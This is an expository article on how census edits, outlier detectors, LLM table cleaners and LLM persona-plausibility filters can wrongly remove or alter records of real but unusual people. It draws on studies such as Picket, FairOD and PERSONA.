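In 2013 the US Supreme Court struck down part of the Defense of Marriage Act. That year the American Community Survey began to report same-sex spouses as married and found 251,695 households with married same-sex couples, according to the Census Bureau's *Same-sex Married Couples Edit Change in 2013 ACS 1-Year Data Products*. Other surveys and the 2020 census later did the same.

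The Bureau also changed the question, and the 2019 survey offered separate answers for "opposite-sex" and "same-sex" spouses and partners (Walker, Kreider and Taylor 2022, *Implementation of the Revised Relationship to Householder Item*). If the answers on an electronic form conflict, the program asks the respondent to confirm each person's sex and then, if neither changes, the relationship. If a conflict remains, the Bureau uses first names to resolve it when possible. In 2019 it changed the recorded sex of about 331,000 adults and the relationship of about 226,000 to make the answers agree.

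In 2013, 44.0% of same-sex married couples had at least one partner whose name conflicted with their recorded sex. By 2018, before the new question was introduced, the share had fallen to 19.2%, probably because more people were answering online. In 2019 it fell to 3.2%. Some of that last drop may be circular, because the Bureau had started using names to correct the records, and Walker and colleagues also used names to judge them. But the earlier drop suggests that asking people to confirm their answers prevents many mistakes.

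### The widowed boys of 1950

Coale and Stephan (1962), in *The Case of the Indians and the Teen-Age Widows*, noticed that the 1950 US census tables contained surprisingly many 14-year-old widowers. The tables showed fewer widowers at some older teenage ages, although the number should rise with age.

Coale and Stephan concluded that the clerks who transferred the answers to punched cards had punched a small fraction of them one column too far to the right. The digit for sex then fell in the column for the first digit of age, and the first digit of age fell in the column for the second. A man in his forties became 14, and the last digit of his age could land in the column for marital status and make him a widower. The number fell at age 15 because there were fewer men in their fifties to be misrecorded that way.

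As with the pensioner recorded as a seven-year-old, deleting the widowed boys would have removed real people from the census. The same error also turned some white children into Native American boys of 10 to 14 when it moved the code for "child" into the column for race. These records looked ordinary, so a filter would have passed them. Coale and Stephan found the error by comparing totals that should have changed smoothly with age. Checking one record at a time could not have revealed it.

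### Joke answers in school surveys

Some teenagers give false survey answers for fun, unlike the census clerks, whose errors were accidental. Researchers call these teenagers mischievous responders. A student who claims to be blind, to have several children and to use heroin every day may be joking. Such answers, like the clerks' errors, distort results most for small groups.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 students have a physical disability, and 10% of students drink heavily whether or not they are disabled. Another 50 students falsely claim both a disability and heavy drinking. The survey would then show 250 disabled students, of whom 70, or 28%, drink heavily, so false answers from 0.5% of students would create a gap of 18 percentage points.

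In *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders*, Robinson-Cimpian (2014) studied how mischievous answers affect comparisons between groups. He used anonymous questionnaires from 11,829 students in grades 9 to 12 and compared them by sexual identity, gender identity and physical disability. He then re-estimated the gaps without students who gave unusual answers to several questions that should have little to do with the comparison. Every gap he examined was very sensitive to whether these students were included.

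Some of the students removed by a screen for joke answers may have told the truth. A girl who uses a wheelchair, is exceptionally short and has a child will give several rare answers, and a screen that counts rare answers will flag her as probably joking. If members of a minority really do have more unusual lives, the screen will remove a larger share of them than of other students, and may remove those with the most serious problems.

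In the example above, suppose a screen removes 45 of the 50 jokers and 20 of the 200 disabled students. If the 20 drink as much as other students, the group's apparent rate of heavy drinking falls to about 12%, close to the truth. If half of the 20 drink heavily, it falls to about 8%, and disabled students appear to drink less than everyone else. The survey alone cannot show whether a gap shrank because the screen removed jokes or because it removed the people who were worst off.

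Robinson-Cimpian proposed his procedure as a sensitivity analysis, comparing results with and without the suspect students, and he called them only "potentially" mischievous. To find out who is joking, researchers need another source. In *An Exploratory Study About Inaccuracy and Invalidity in Adolescent Self-Report Surveys*, Fan and colleagues (2006) compared a school questionnaire with later interviews in students' homes. The interviews contradicted many of the claims to be adopted or to use an artificial limb.

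### How people could find the mistakes

People could challenge the census edits because the Bureau had published its rules. When it announced in 2008 that it would use the same edit in 2010, advocacy groups formed a campaign called Our Families Count. *Measuring Same-Sex Relationships*, an article in Contexts, describes how the Bureau kept the edit but agreed to publish state counts of the couples who had reported themselves as spouses. A developer who asks a language model whether a person seems realistic also has a written prompt, but the prompt seldom lists the combinations of traits that will fail. Those depend on the model and may change when the developer switches to a newer one.

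The Bureau also kept the original answers, so Fields and Clark could compare the groups before the edit merged them, and O'Connell and Lofquist could later count the couples who had reported a marriage. This was harder for people outside the Bureau because the public files for 2000 contained only the edited answers and marked both changed and unaltered relationships as "not allocated". Black and colleagues had to use changes to marital status instead, which identified the altered couples correctly about 90% of the time. By 2012 the survey's public files had a code for "Spouse changed to unmarried partner", according to the Census Bureau's *Same-Sex Married Couples Edit Change in 2013 ACS PUMS Files*.

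The Census Bureau kept the old figures when it revised the 2010 count. Its director, Robert Groves, said in a press release that it would publish the original, revised and survey figures together. A language model filter that discards what it rejects leaves no original data to compare with the result.

The most useful check came from other data on the same population. The annual survey showed that the 2010 count was too high, and the Social Security files showed that the name check had worked fairly well. A developer who filters real records may have similar files to consult, but those files won't include invented people.

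## Automated cleaning of records and text

Statisticians at the Census Bureau wrote each edit to catch a particular contradiction. A company that retrains a prediction model every night on new customer records has little time to write such edits. Many developers therefore use general-purpose outlier detectors, which flag any value that lies far from the rest. These programs contain no rules about families or jobs, so they treat an accurate record of an unusual life the same as a typing error if both are equally far from the average.

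### How three detectors treat the same woman

The table below lists 12 invented retired people, and every entry is correct. Like the grandmother from the first section, L has a high income and two school-age grandchildren living with her.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 81 | 77 | 69 | 84 | 66 | 72 | 75 | 70 | 67 | 79 | 65 | 73 |
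| Income ($1,000) | 22 | 25 | 28 | 30 | 31 | 34 | 36 | 38 | 41 | 45 | 52 | 179 |
| Schoolchildren at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The simplest rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around the mean. The mean income in the table is $46,750 and the standard deviation is about $42,500, so the upper limit is about $174,300. L's income is just above it. Most of the spread comes from L, and without her the standard deviation would be about $8,900. If a thirteenth person with an income of $150,000 joined the table, the limit would rise to about $204,000 and the rule would flag neither that person nor L.

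A few extreme values have less effect on the interquartile rule. A quarter of the 12 people have incomes below $29,000 and a quarter have incomes above $43,000. The rule extends the range between these quartiles by one and a half times its width on each side, which gives limits of $8,000 and $64,000. L is far outside them, and the thirteenth person would be too. The rule is especially strict where most people share the same value. In the last row of the table both quartiles are 0, so both limits are 0 and the rule flags anyone who has a child at home.

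An isolation forest uses the whole record. It picks a trait at random, cuts the table in two at a random point between the trait's lowest and highest values, and repeats this on each part until everyone is alone. It does this many times, and the people who need the fewest cuts on average get the highest outlier scores. Any cut on the number of children separates L from the others at once. A cut on income does so 81% of the time, because $127,000 of the $157,000 range lies between her and the next person. A cut on age never does, because 73 is an ordinary age in this table. The chance that the first cut isolates her is therefore

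(1 + 0.81 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.60

D, the oldest, is the next easiest person to isolate, with a chance of about 5%. The developer also decides what share of records to flag. At a setting of 1%, the program flags the top 1% even if the data contains no errors.

Some pipelines delete a flagged record, and others replace the flagged value with a typical one. If a program replaces L's income and number of children with the medians, her record describes a 73-year-old with an income of $35,000 a year and no children at home. Like a census edit, this keeps her in the data but makes her look like a typical pensioner.

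### Why detectors flag small groups more often

Suppose most students at a university are about 20 years old and the rest, the mature students, are about 30. Ages in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. If 1% of students are mature students, the overall mean is 20.1, and a rule that flags ages more than three standard deviations from the mean has an upper limit of 26.8. It flags about 95% of the mature students and fewer than one in 1,000 of the others. If 30% are mature students, the mean rises to 23 and the limit to 38, so the rule flags almost none of them. All the ages are correct in both cases, and the results differ only because the group's size changed.

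Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) argue in *FAIROD* that outlier detectors treat social minorities as statistical outliers, because the programs look for whatever is rare and members of a minority group are rare by definition. In a simulation with two groups, as the difference in size grew, the detector gave the smaller group higher outlier scores and flagged a larger share of its members. Removing race or sex from the data doesn't solve the problem, because other traits, such as postcode, often reveal the same information. Each such trait also gives the detector another way to separate the minority from everyone else.

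Shekhar and colleagues focused mainly on detectors that choose people for investigation, for example over suspected fraud. Their detector, FairOD, learns to flag an equal share of each group while roughly preserving an ordinary detector's ranking within each group. They point out that equal shares are not enough, since flagging people at random would also achieve them.

In data cleaning, flagging equal shares of both groups makes sense only if errors are equally common in both. If one group mostly filled in paper forms and the other answered online, a good detector should flag more of the paper forms. Keeping the order within each group also does little to protect its most unusual members, who would still be removed first.

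The direction of the bias depends on the detector. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) simulated two groups of 1,000 people with equal shares of true outliers and then deleted up to 80% of one group at random. An isolation forest wrongly flagged more of the smaller group, because random cuts easily separate people in a thinly populated region. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses records and flags those it reconstructs badly, did the same. A small group contributes little to the total error that training reduces, so the network learns to reconstruct its members less well.

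The local outlier factor method had the opposite bias when the true outliers formed a cluster: it flagged fewer members of the smaller group and more of the larger one. The method compares each person's distance from their nearest neighbours with how far apart those neighbours are. Once the smaller group had thinned out, its ordinary members were also far apart, so its true outliers no longer stood out.

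Another of these simulations more closely represents atypical people. Ding and colleagues gave as many as 40% of one group's members some of the traits typical of the other group. They meant this to represent people who hide their group membership, but note that a naturally mixed population would look similar. All four detectors, including FairOD, then wrongly flagged more of the altered group. Local outlier factor was especially sensitive, because people with the same mixture of traits formed small clusters away from the rest. The isolation forest, which had done worst with a small group, was only slightly biased with a mixed one.

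### Counting the correct records that a filter keeps

To measure wrongful removals, researchers have to know which records are correct. Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas (2020), in *Picket*, took two datasets about people, treated the original records as clean, and added errors to 20% of them. They then had several detectors remove the 20% of records that seemed most suspicious. For each group G they calculated

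γ(G) = clean records of G that the filter kept / all clean records of G

The group's false rejection rate is therefore 1 − γ(G). For each trait, Liu and colleagues added the most common values to a majority group until it covered more than 80% of the records, then put the remaining records in a minority group. The table shows the minority's γ minus the majority's, in percentage points, for four traits when the added errors were random. A negative figure means the filter kept a smaller share of the minority's clean records than of the majority's.

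| Dataset and trait | Isolation forest | One-class SVM | RVAE | Picket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | −44.5 | −3.3 | −2.6 | −5.2 |
| Adult, marital status | −31.1 | −6.8 | −0.1 | −7.1 |
| Marketing, language | −56.3 | −47.4 | −7.5 | −37.4 |
| Marketing, age | +7.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +2.2 |

A one-class SVM draws a boundary around most of the data and flags what lies outside. RVAE is an autoencoder designed to tolerate errors in its training data, and Picket is the researchers' own neural network. When the isolation forest kept 90% of the racial majority's clean records, it kept only about 45% of the minority's. Across all 12 traits and both kinds of added error, it kept a smaller share of the minority's clean records than of the majority's in 22 of 24 comparisons.

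RVAE had much smaller gaps on the same data, so a filter may not have to lose so many correct minority records. But a detector that does well with one kind of error may do badly with another. Picket's gap for marital status grew from 7.1 points to 25.2 when the added errors followed a pattern instead of being random. The calculation also counts any mistakes in the original records as clean data, so some of these removals could have been justified.

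### What cleaning did to trained models

The pattern was less clear in data without added errors. Guha, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, studied five public datasets that researchers often use to test models for bias. Two contain US census records (48,844 and 378,817 people), two contain credit records (150,000 and 1,000) and one contains heart patients' measurements (70,000). The researchers compared a privileged group with a disadvantaged one by sex, race or age, such as men with women, and also by two traits together, such as white men with Black women.

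Five detectors searched for blank fields, for outliers under each of the three rules described above, and for wrong labels, such as a reliable borrower recorded as unreliable. They flagged up to 51% of a group's records. Adult, the older census dataset, was the only dataset in which all five flagged significantly different shares of the two groups.

Guha and colleagues found that blank fields were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons based on one trait and two of three based on two traits. Outliers showed no consistent pattern, and the three rules for detecting them often gave different results. The program for detecting wrong labels flagged a larger share of the privileged group in most comparisons. The researchers concluded that they lacked evidence that errors in general were more common in disadvantaged groups. They could not count false rejections because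 nobody had checked the records against a reliable source.

These results are compatible with those for Picket because the two studies looked at different groups. Women are about half the population, so being a woman does little to make a record an outlier. Liu and colleagues' minority groups contained only the rarer values of each trait. An atypical person is rarer still, and neither study measured what happened to people with rare combinations of many traits.

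Guha and colleagues then repaired the flagged records and compared models trained on the repaired and original data, evaluating 26,400 models. They filled blanks with a typical value or a marker for "missing", replaced outliers with a typical value, and reversed labels that seemed wrong. Their measures of fairness included equal opportunity and predictive parity. In lending, for example, equal opportunity requires that reliable borrowers have the same chance of approval in both groups, while predictive parity requires that the same share of approved borrowers in each group turn out to be reliable.

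The table gives the percentage of tests in which cleaning made each measure significantly worse or better, for groups defined by one trait. In the remaining tests, the change was not significant.

| What they repaired | Accuracy: worse / better | Equal opportunity: worse / better | Predictive parity: worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank fields | 13.0 / 43.5 | 37.0 / 14.8 | 22.2 / 30.6 |
| Outliers | 47.6 / 22.2 | 48.7 / 3.7 | 23.8 / 14.8 |
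| Labels | 23.8 / 61.9 | 4.8 / 81.0 | 47.6 / 33.3 |

Repairing outliers did the most harm. It lowered accuracy in nearly half the tests and worsened equal opportunity 13 times as often as it improved it. Guha and colleagues think this is because many of the flagged values were correct. The interquartile rule, which can flag large parts of a dataset, harmed fairness in about 42% of cases, compared with 35% for the isolation forest and 28% for the standard deviation rule.

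Other repairs were often worthwhile. Correcting labels usually improved accuracy and made reliable borrowers' chances more equal, but it often reduced predictive parity. Filling in missing values seldom harmed accuracy, and for groups defined by two traits it improved predictive parity in 51.9% of tests and worsened it in 5.6%. Of the 60 combinations of dataset, trait, error type and fairness measure, 53 had at least one cleaning method that did not make fairness worse, 30 had at least one that improved it, and 17 had at least one that improved both fairness and accuracy.

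The most successful repair for blank fields in categorical columns, such as occupation, was to fill them with a marker for "missing". It improved fairness in 35 cases, compared with 18 for the alternatives. A blank can contain information about a person. In the newer census dataset, for instance, people under 18 have no occupation listed because the question did not apply to them. The marker lets a model learn this, whereas inserting the most common occupation would record a schoolchild as having a job.

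The tests may understate the harm to atypical people, because Guha and colleagues also repaired the outliers in the test data. If L were in that data, the model would be scored on its prediction for a pensioner with $35,000 a year and no children at home, rather than for a woman with L's real income and family.

### Language models as table cleaners

Language models could avoid some of these mistakes because they can use the meaning of a record. For example, a model could take into account that L had been a manager, which makes her income easier to believe. *Ensembling LLM-Induced Decision Trees for Explainable and Robust Error Detection* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes wrongly flagging "rare but legitimate values" as a weakness of statistical detectors.

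Asking a model about every entry in a large table is expensive, so recent systems ask about a few and extend the answers to the rest. *ZeroED* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups similar entries within each column and picks the one nearest the centre of each group, about 5% of entries in all. A language model labels these entries right or wrong, and the rest of each group gets the same label. The model also writes short programs that test for likely errors. If an entry labelled right fails more than half of these tests, the system drops it from its examples of correct data. The system then trains a small neural network on the remaining examples and uses it to check the whole table.

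An unusual but correct entry may get the same label as an error it resembles, or it may fail the tests and be left out of the examples of correct data, which gives the network less evidence that such entries can be right. Ni and colleagues recognise that a rare value isn't necessarily wrong. But one of their examples assumes that a person's name determines their gender, the assumption that would have rejected the Italian man called Andrea.

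Wang and colleagues use GPT-5 to write decision trees, which are sequences of checks that a person can read. Their system, ForestED, combines several trees and gives more weight to those that seem reliable. For each tree, they show the model some of the table's most unusual rows, which may help it allow for odd values that are correct, or may lead it to write rules against them. On a large synthetic tax table, every entry that ForestED flagged was wrong, and it found 72% of the errors. Language models can therefore help write very precise filters, at least for errors that follow clear patterns.

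ForestED did less well on a table of 2,614 billionaires, with 22 fields each, to which researchers had added errors. About 70% of the entries it flagged contained errors, and it found 56% of all the errors. These averages imply roughly 1,300 false flags, or one for every two people in the table. When Wang and colleagues tested ZeroED on the same table, more than 60% of the entries it flagged were correct. Both systems' precision varied widely between runs, so a billionaire whose record passed in one run might have been flagged in the next.

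Such figures don't show whose correct entries a system flags. The false rejections might be spread evenly, or they might fall mostly on the few women or the youngest heirs. No one appears to have published a language model table cleaner's false rejections by demographic group. The calculation would need little more than a column for the group and the correct version of the table, which benchmarks like these already include. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) trains language models to insert realistic errors into tables, which could provide more test data.

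In *TabClean* (2026), a language model writes reusable cleaning programs instead of repairing entries one by one. This could make wrongful rejections easier to find or prevent, because a reviewer can read the program and object to a rule, much as advocacy groups objected to the published census edits. But if nobody reads the program, it will repeat any mistake on every new table.

*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) includes cleaning instructions for models that answer questions from faulty tables. Under these instructions, the model should identify placeholder codes, such as 999 for an unknown age, by their role in the table and their repeated conflicts with other fields, "not merely from being negative, large, rare, or zero-padded". Before dropping a record, the model should try to recover the correct value from other columns, and it should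 change nothing if the evidence is ambiguous. A model that followed these instructions would leave L's income unchanged.

### Quality filters for training text

Developers also filter the web pages used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Many use a quality classifier, a program that learns to distinguish ordinary web pages from reference text the developer considers good, such as books and encyclopedia articles. The classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles the reference text, and the developer discards low-scoring pages.

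A quality classifier can remove text by atypical people if they write in a different style or about different subjects, but it is not a plausibility filter, because it doesn't assess whether the life described on a page is realistic. It could accept a polished article about a five-year-old accountant, and it might reject L's own account of raising her grandchildren because of its spelling.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied whose pages such filters remove. They collected 10.3 million self-descriptions by website owners and identified the owners' interests, social roles and locations. They then applied ten quality and English-language filters. The English filters wrongly removed English pages from some parts of the world. Some of the quality classifiers in effect selected pages by topic, so a page about an unusual occupation could be removed because the reference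 text seldom covers that subject.

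## Language models as filters for synthetic people

Developers who screen synthetic people have no original records to check the profiles against, so they rely on what a language model has learned about people. The source of the traits and the wording of the prompt determine whether the screening removes only nonsensical profiles or also ones that match real people. Papers are often vague about one or both.

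### PERSONA and its consistency check

Castricato and colleagues built PERSONA to test pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make models serve people with different values. They wanted invented users who resemble the US population. Ordinary census tables show little about how traits combine, so the researchers used public microdata from the American Community Survey, in which each row contains one real respondent's answers.

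From these files they sampled traits such as age, ancestry, education, income and type of household. GPT-4 then checked each profile for consistency and removed about 8.5% of "configurations". If the 1,586 finished personas are those left after a single round of checks, GPT-4 rejected about 147 of 1,733 candidates. They took personality scores from published frequencies and quirks from a hand-picked list, and GPT-4 wrote open-ended parts such as lifestyle.

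The researchers write that they "directly sample a subset of attributes" from the microdata. They may have built each profile from several answers in one respondent's row, or drawn each answer from a different row. Because the paper leaves this unclear, the figure does not show that 8.5% of real people failed GPT-4's check.

The paper prints the full profile of the grandmother from the first section, and her traits suggest that the researchers copied rows. She has Filipino ancestry, was born in the Philippines, became a US citizen by naturalization and lives in a household that speaks an Asian or Pacific Island language. Separate draws would almost never produce such a match. The low rejection rate also suggests copying, since separate draws of some 20 traits would produce mostly nonsense, and a check that removed only 8.5% would leave most of it in. But the researchers chose which example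 to print, and they may have drawn some traits together and others separately.

The order of the steps is also unclear. According to the caption of a diagram, GPT-4 checked the census traits first, the program drew again if they failed, and the invented details came afterwards. The list of steps in the main text puts the check last. It also describes the step as "resolving inconsistencies (or pruning)", so GPT-4 may have repaired some profiles instead of rejecting them. The meaning of a rejection depends on both questions:

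| | Check before the invented details | Check after the invented details |
|---|---|---|
| All census traits from one respondent | A real respondent reported the rejected combination, though perhaps by mistake | The combination may be real, and an invented quirk or lifestyle may have caused the rejection |
| Traits from different respondents | The combination may be impossible, or rare but real | Either the combination or an invented detail may be at fault |

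Only in the top left case would every rejection remove a combination that a survey respondent had reported.

The paper prints neither the rejected profiles, which would help to settle this, nor GPT-4's instructions for the check. SynthLabs' *Dataset Card for PERSONAS (Synthetic-Personas)* refers readers to the paper for all the prompts, but the prompts there are for criticising and revising chatbot answers. Castricato and colleagues have put four datasets online, which contain personas, questions and preference data but apparently no rejected profiles.

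The paper's example of an inconsistent profile is someone under 18 who makes hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. That is very unusual, but a 17-year-old who has inherited a block of flats could truthfully report it. If GPT-4 applied the same standard, it removed some profiles that were unusual but possible.

The two complete profiles in the paper suggest a more lenient check. GPT-4 evidently accepted the grandmother, despite her high income and two household fields that seem to conflict. The other profile is of a ten-year-old girl in grade 3, who is probably older than most of her classmates and is listed as both a student and "unemployed". GPT-4 therefore didn't reject all unusual profiles, but two chosen examples can't show how it treated them in general.

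### Why matching histograms cannot settle the matter

Castricato and colleagues compare histograms of their personas with histograms of census data and report that the two "correlate strongly if not perfectly". This is good evidence that the filter did not remove most pensioners, for example. But each histogram shows the distribution of only one trait, and a filter can remove rare combinations of traits without changing any of these distributions.

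Suppose half of a population is 65 or older and half is retired:

| | Retired | Working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or older | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Under 65 | 2% | 48% | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A filter that rates older workers and early retirees as implausible deletes both groups, each of which is 2% of the data. Of every 100 people, 96 remain, of whom 48 are 65 or older and 48 are retired, so the age and retirement histograms still show an even split. But the data no longer contains anyone who works past 65 or retires before it, and the correlation between age and retirement has risen from 0.92 to 1.

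The two losses could go unnoticed even if they didn't balance exactly. If the filter deleted only the early retirees, the share of people under 65 would fall from 50% to 49%. In a random sample of 1,586 people, chance typically moves that share by about 1.3 percentage points, so nobody could attribute the change to the filter.

Tables that cross two traits would reveal the missing groups in this example, but they work less well for rarer combinations. If one person in 1,000 has a combination, a random sample of 1,586 people will miss it about 20% of the time even if no filter is used. To find out whether a filter removes such people, a researcher has to examine the rejected profiles or run the filter on profiles of real people.

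### PersonaGen's middle label

A yes-or-no question about plausibility makes a model group rare people with either ordinary or impossible ones. Inoshita and Harada's PersonaGen pipeline avoids this with the label "rare but plausible".

PersonaGen first draws an age group, a gender, an occupation and one of 32 personality types, using frequencies from real statistics. After applying the fixed rules and the three-label check, it adds seven background traits, including education, family structure, religion and income. A language model then checks the enlarged profile in a similar way. Finally, the program chooses a scene and a writing style, such as a chat with a doctor, written from a hospital lobby in polite language mixed with youth slang, and the model checks that these are plausible too.

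Each check increases the chance that an unusual person is filtered out. If people with a rare combination of traits had a 90% chance of passing each of the two profile checks, and the checks were independent, only 81% would pass both.

The middle label, "rare but plausible", also can't help people whom the program never draws. PersonaGen matches income to typical life stages and gives elderly personas low incomes similar to pensions, so the program would seldom draw a retired manager with $178,900 a year for the model to label.

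Inoshita and Harada's experiments concern the 3,500 emotional messages that the personas produced, and their account of the method doesn't give the share of profiles under each label. So it isn't known how many profiles the middle label kept from being rejected, or whether the model would have rejected the same profiles if asked a yes-or-no question. The design still seems better than a yes-or-no question, because it takes almost no extra effort and a developer who stores the labels can review the "rare but plausible" profiles separately.

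### Checking a persona against its source

In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) instead started from what real people had written about themselves, so their model could check a persona for accuracy.

The researchers started with a public archive of 681,000 blog posts. They dropped very short posts and those without words such as "I" or "my", which left about 500,000. A language model then graded these for quality and harmfulness, and 368,000 passed. For each blogger with at least six remaining posts, the model wrote a short description supported by evidence from the text.

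A second model scored each description from 1 to 10 for faithfulness to the posts, coverage of the author's main traits, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. To pass, a persona needed more than 8 for overall quality and more than 7 on each of the others, and about 30% failed. Together with other sources, this produced more than 160,000 personas.

Although this rate is more than three times PERSONA's, the filter may be less likely to reject people for being atypical. A grandmother who blogs about raising schoolchildren on a large pension should pass if the description reports her life correctly. The main risks are that the second model mislabels a surprising but true detail as invented, or that a complicated life doesn't fit within the 100-word limit. The earlier steps could also remove some people. The harmfulness check discards posts about violence, so an author who writes mostly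 about an abusive marriage could be left with fewer than six posts.

Hu and colleagues knew that bloggers differ from the general population, so they reweighted the survivors. They had a model answer a 50-question personality test in the role of each persona and compared the results with the answers of about a million people. The first step gives each persona the weight

w(x) = density of human answers near x / density of persona answers near x

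where x is the persona's set of answers. If 15% of people but only 5% of personas give answers of a certain kind, those personas get a weight of 3 and the program draws them three times as often as it otherwise would. A second step, optimal transport, matches the selected personas to individual human answers and favours those that fit closely.

The reweighted set came 38% to 50% closer to the human answers than the best competing persona set, depending on which of three models played the personas. On three other questionnaires that the researchers hadn't used to set the weights, its average error was roughly a third lower than the best competitor's. Earlier persona sets contained few people who were both introverted and emotionally unstable, and the reweighted set included many more of them.

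This is a gain for people with unusual personalities. But the weights reflect age, job or family only where these affect the personality answers, so they may not restore the right number of grandmothers with schoolchildren. The main comparisons also use only personas that passed the quality filter, so they don't show how the filter affected variety.

Some of the variety may disappear again when the pipeline adapts personas to a particular country. Printed prompts specify "typical views on family life, work-life balance, and social welfare" for a German persona, "mainstream perspectives" on national identity and other subjects for an American one, and someone "representative of the general populace" for Hong Kong. Adapted personas matched the target groups' survey answers about 9% better on average than unadapted ones did. This improvement is plausible even if the prompts remove dissenters,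 because a thousand typical Germans will probably resemble the German population more than a thousand people from all over the world do.

### What PersonaFactory's rejection rate reveals

The model MiniMax-M2.5 judged PersonaFactory's profiles and rejected about 35,600 of them. It scored each profile for internal coherence, whether the job suited the place, whether the person would credibly use a chatbot, stereotyping and general realism. Doan and colleagues report how often profiles failed each test, which gives some idea of why the model rejected so many.

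Most of the rejections seem to come from the first test, coherence. Of the profiles with stored verdicts, 3.7% failed it, compared with 0.7% on whether the job suited the region, 0.3% on credibility as a chatbot user and 0.2% on stereotyping. A coherence failure could mean that a biography contradicted itself, or that the judge rated a possible combination of facts as implausible, as with the grandmother's household.

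The rejection rate also varied with the model that wrote the profile, from 2.1% for Gemma to 5.4% for Ministral and 6.0% for GLM. The program had fixed each person's age, gender, region, occupation and a few other traits before the model began writing. If the judge had rejected profiles mainly because of these combinations of traits, it should have rejected similar shares from all three models. So the combinations probably account for less than half of the rejections, and bad writing for most of the rest.

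The estimate is rough because the three models may not have covered the same regions equally, and because a good writer can make an odd combination believable by explaining it. Even if the fixed traits caused only 2% of candidates to fail, that would be about 16,000 profiles.

Other limits in PersonaFactory don't depend on the judge. The bank contains only people aged 18 to 80; the researchers excluded minors because they consider it unethical to simulate them. A program also rejects any profile with fewer than two "linguistic quirks" before it reaches the judge, so everyone in the bank has noticeable writing habits.

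After the judge had finished, a diversity filter worked in the opposite direction by removing 17,092 profiles that were near-duplicates or belonged to groups that had reached their maximum size. A filter like this reduces the number of common types and so raises the share of rare ones, but it can't restore profiles the judge has already rejected.

The researchers set quotas by country and drew occupations from their own list of 575, so the bank doesn't match the world's population. Indonesia, for example, has more profiles than China or India. The researchers meant the bank to produce varied conversations, and for that purpose, whether unusual people appear at all matters more than exact proportions.

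### Why rejection rates are hard to compare

People screened the profiles for *The Chameleon's Limit*, removing five-year-old accountants but deliberately keeping unusual people, such as disagreeable accountants. Even so, they rejected 856 of 2,000 profiles (43%) as incomplete or inconsistent, about five times PERSONA's rate. The study's program had assembled profiles from 26 kinds of trait without relying on any one survey, so it produced more inconsistent or incomplete profiles.

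A high rejection rate can thus result from a poor generator. If 1,000 candidates include 400 impossible people and the filter rejects exactly those 400, its rejection rate is 40% even though it made no mistakes. A filter with a low rejection rate can still remove a whole group, as in the first section's example.

### Pipelines that rely less on rejection

A developer can avoid most absurd profiles by sampling related traits together. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes a public collection of about 53 million personas for seven countries, which the company also uses to train its Nemotron models. Its example of an absurd profile is a three-year-old surgeon in Singapore who has been married for 30 years. To prevent such results, NVIDIA uses a probabilistic graphical model, a map of which traits depend directly on which others, with probabilities taken from census tables, administrative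 records and surveys.

A model of this kind can produce rare people without a test of whether they seem realistic. It produces them in the right numbers only if it includes the relevant connections between traits. For example, suppose retired farmers live with their grandchildren more often than retired managers do. A model that links household type to age but not to occupation will miss this difference.

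Language models then write the rest of each persona under instructions to keep it "internally consistent", and some unusual traits may be lost at this stage. The program gives the final writing step a person's skills and career goals only if the person is at least 16, so it would leave out the skills of a 14-year-old concert violinist. It also replaces personality scores with five descriptions. Anyone who scores from 65 to 80 on openness, where the average is 50, is described as "highly imaginative and intellectually curious", so the most extreme people get the same description as moderately extreme ones.

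NVIDIA's document doesn't describe a step that rejects implausible people. However, NVIDIA (2025) credits an "ever-expanding set of validators and evaluators" in its catalogue entry for the US collection, and that set could include such a step.

Some pipelines choose between drafts instead of accepting or rejecting them one at a time. *Privasis* (2026), which creates artificial private records such as messages and documents, has a language model compare two drafts and pick the more specific and realistic one. A later filter removes about 6% of records because of errors during generation, not counting the drafts that lost a comparison.

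Having a judge choose between two drafts can make unusual details much rarer. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an unusual detail and the two drafts are independent. If the judge always picks a draft without the detail when there is one, the detail survives only when both drafts have it, which happens 1% of the time. If the judge picks the ordinary draft in 60% of the pairs where only one draft has the detail, the share falls only to 8.2%. In Privasis, the demand for specific drafts may counteract this effect, since unusual details are often specific.

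*FORGETMENOT* (2026) goes further by giving its personas rare traits. It tests whether commercial AI agents leak what they remember about their users, using personas with about 83 traits each. The researchers generate "rare but plausible" values because an agent could guess a common one, while an agent that repeats an unusual detail almost certainly remembered it. The pipeline still requires realistic combinations, so its personas may have rare traits that go together in ordinary ways.

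*Persona Generators* (2026) makes variety the main goal. It used language models to repeatedly rewrite the code that produces personas, and selected versions that covered a wider range of traits and opinions. The resulting personas also matched real distributions of human traits better than those from competing methods designed to imitate human statistics. In these tests, at least, developers could include more unusual people without making the personas less realistic.

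### The pipelines compared

| Pipeline | What the check asks | Is the prompt printed? | Rejected | Reference data | Rejected profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSONA (Castricato and colleagues) | Is the persona "self consistent"? | No | About 8.5% | US survey microdata | None in the public datasets |
| PersonaGen (Inoshita and Harada) | "Natural", "rare but plausible" or "implausible"? | Only the labels, in the method section | No figure in the method section | Population statistics and surveys | No release mentioned |
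| Population-aligned personas (Hu and colleagues) | Does the persona describe the author accurately and well? | In an appendix | About 30% | Blogs, then a personality survey of a million people | No release mentioned |
| PersonaFactory (Doan and colleagues) | Is the profile coherent, realistic and free of stereotypes? | Not among the main prompts | About 4.5% | The researchers' own lists of places and jobs | The public bank contains the accepted profiles |
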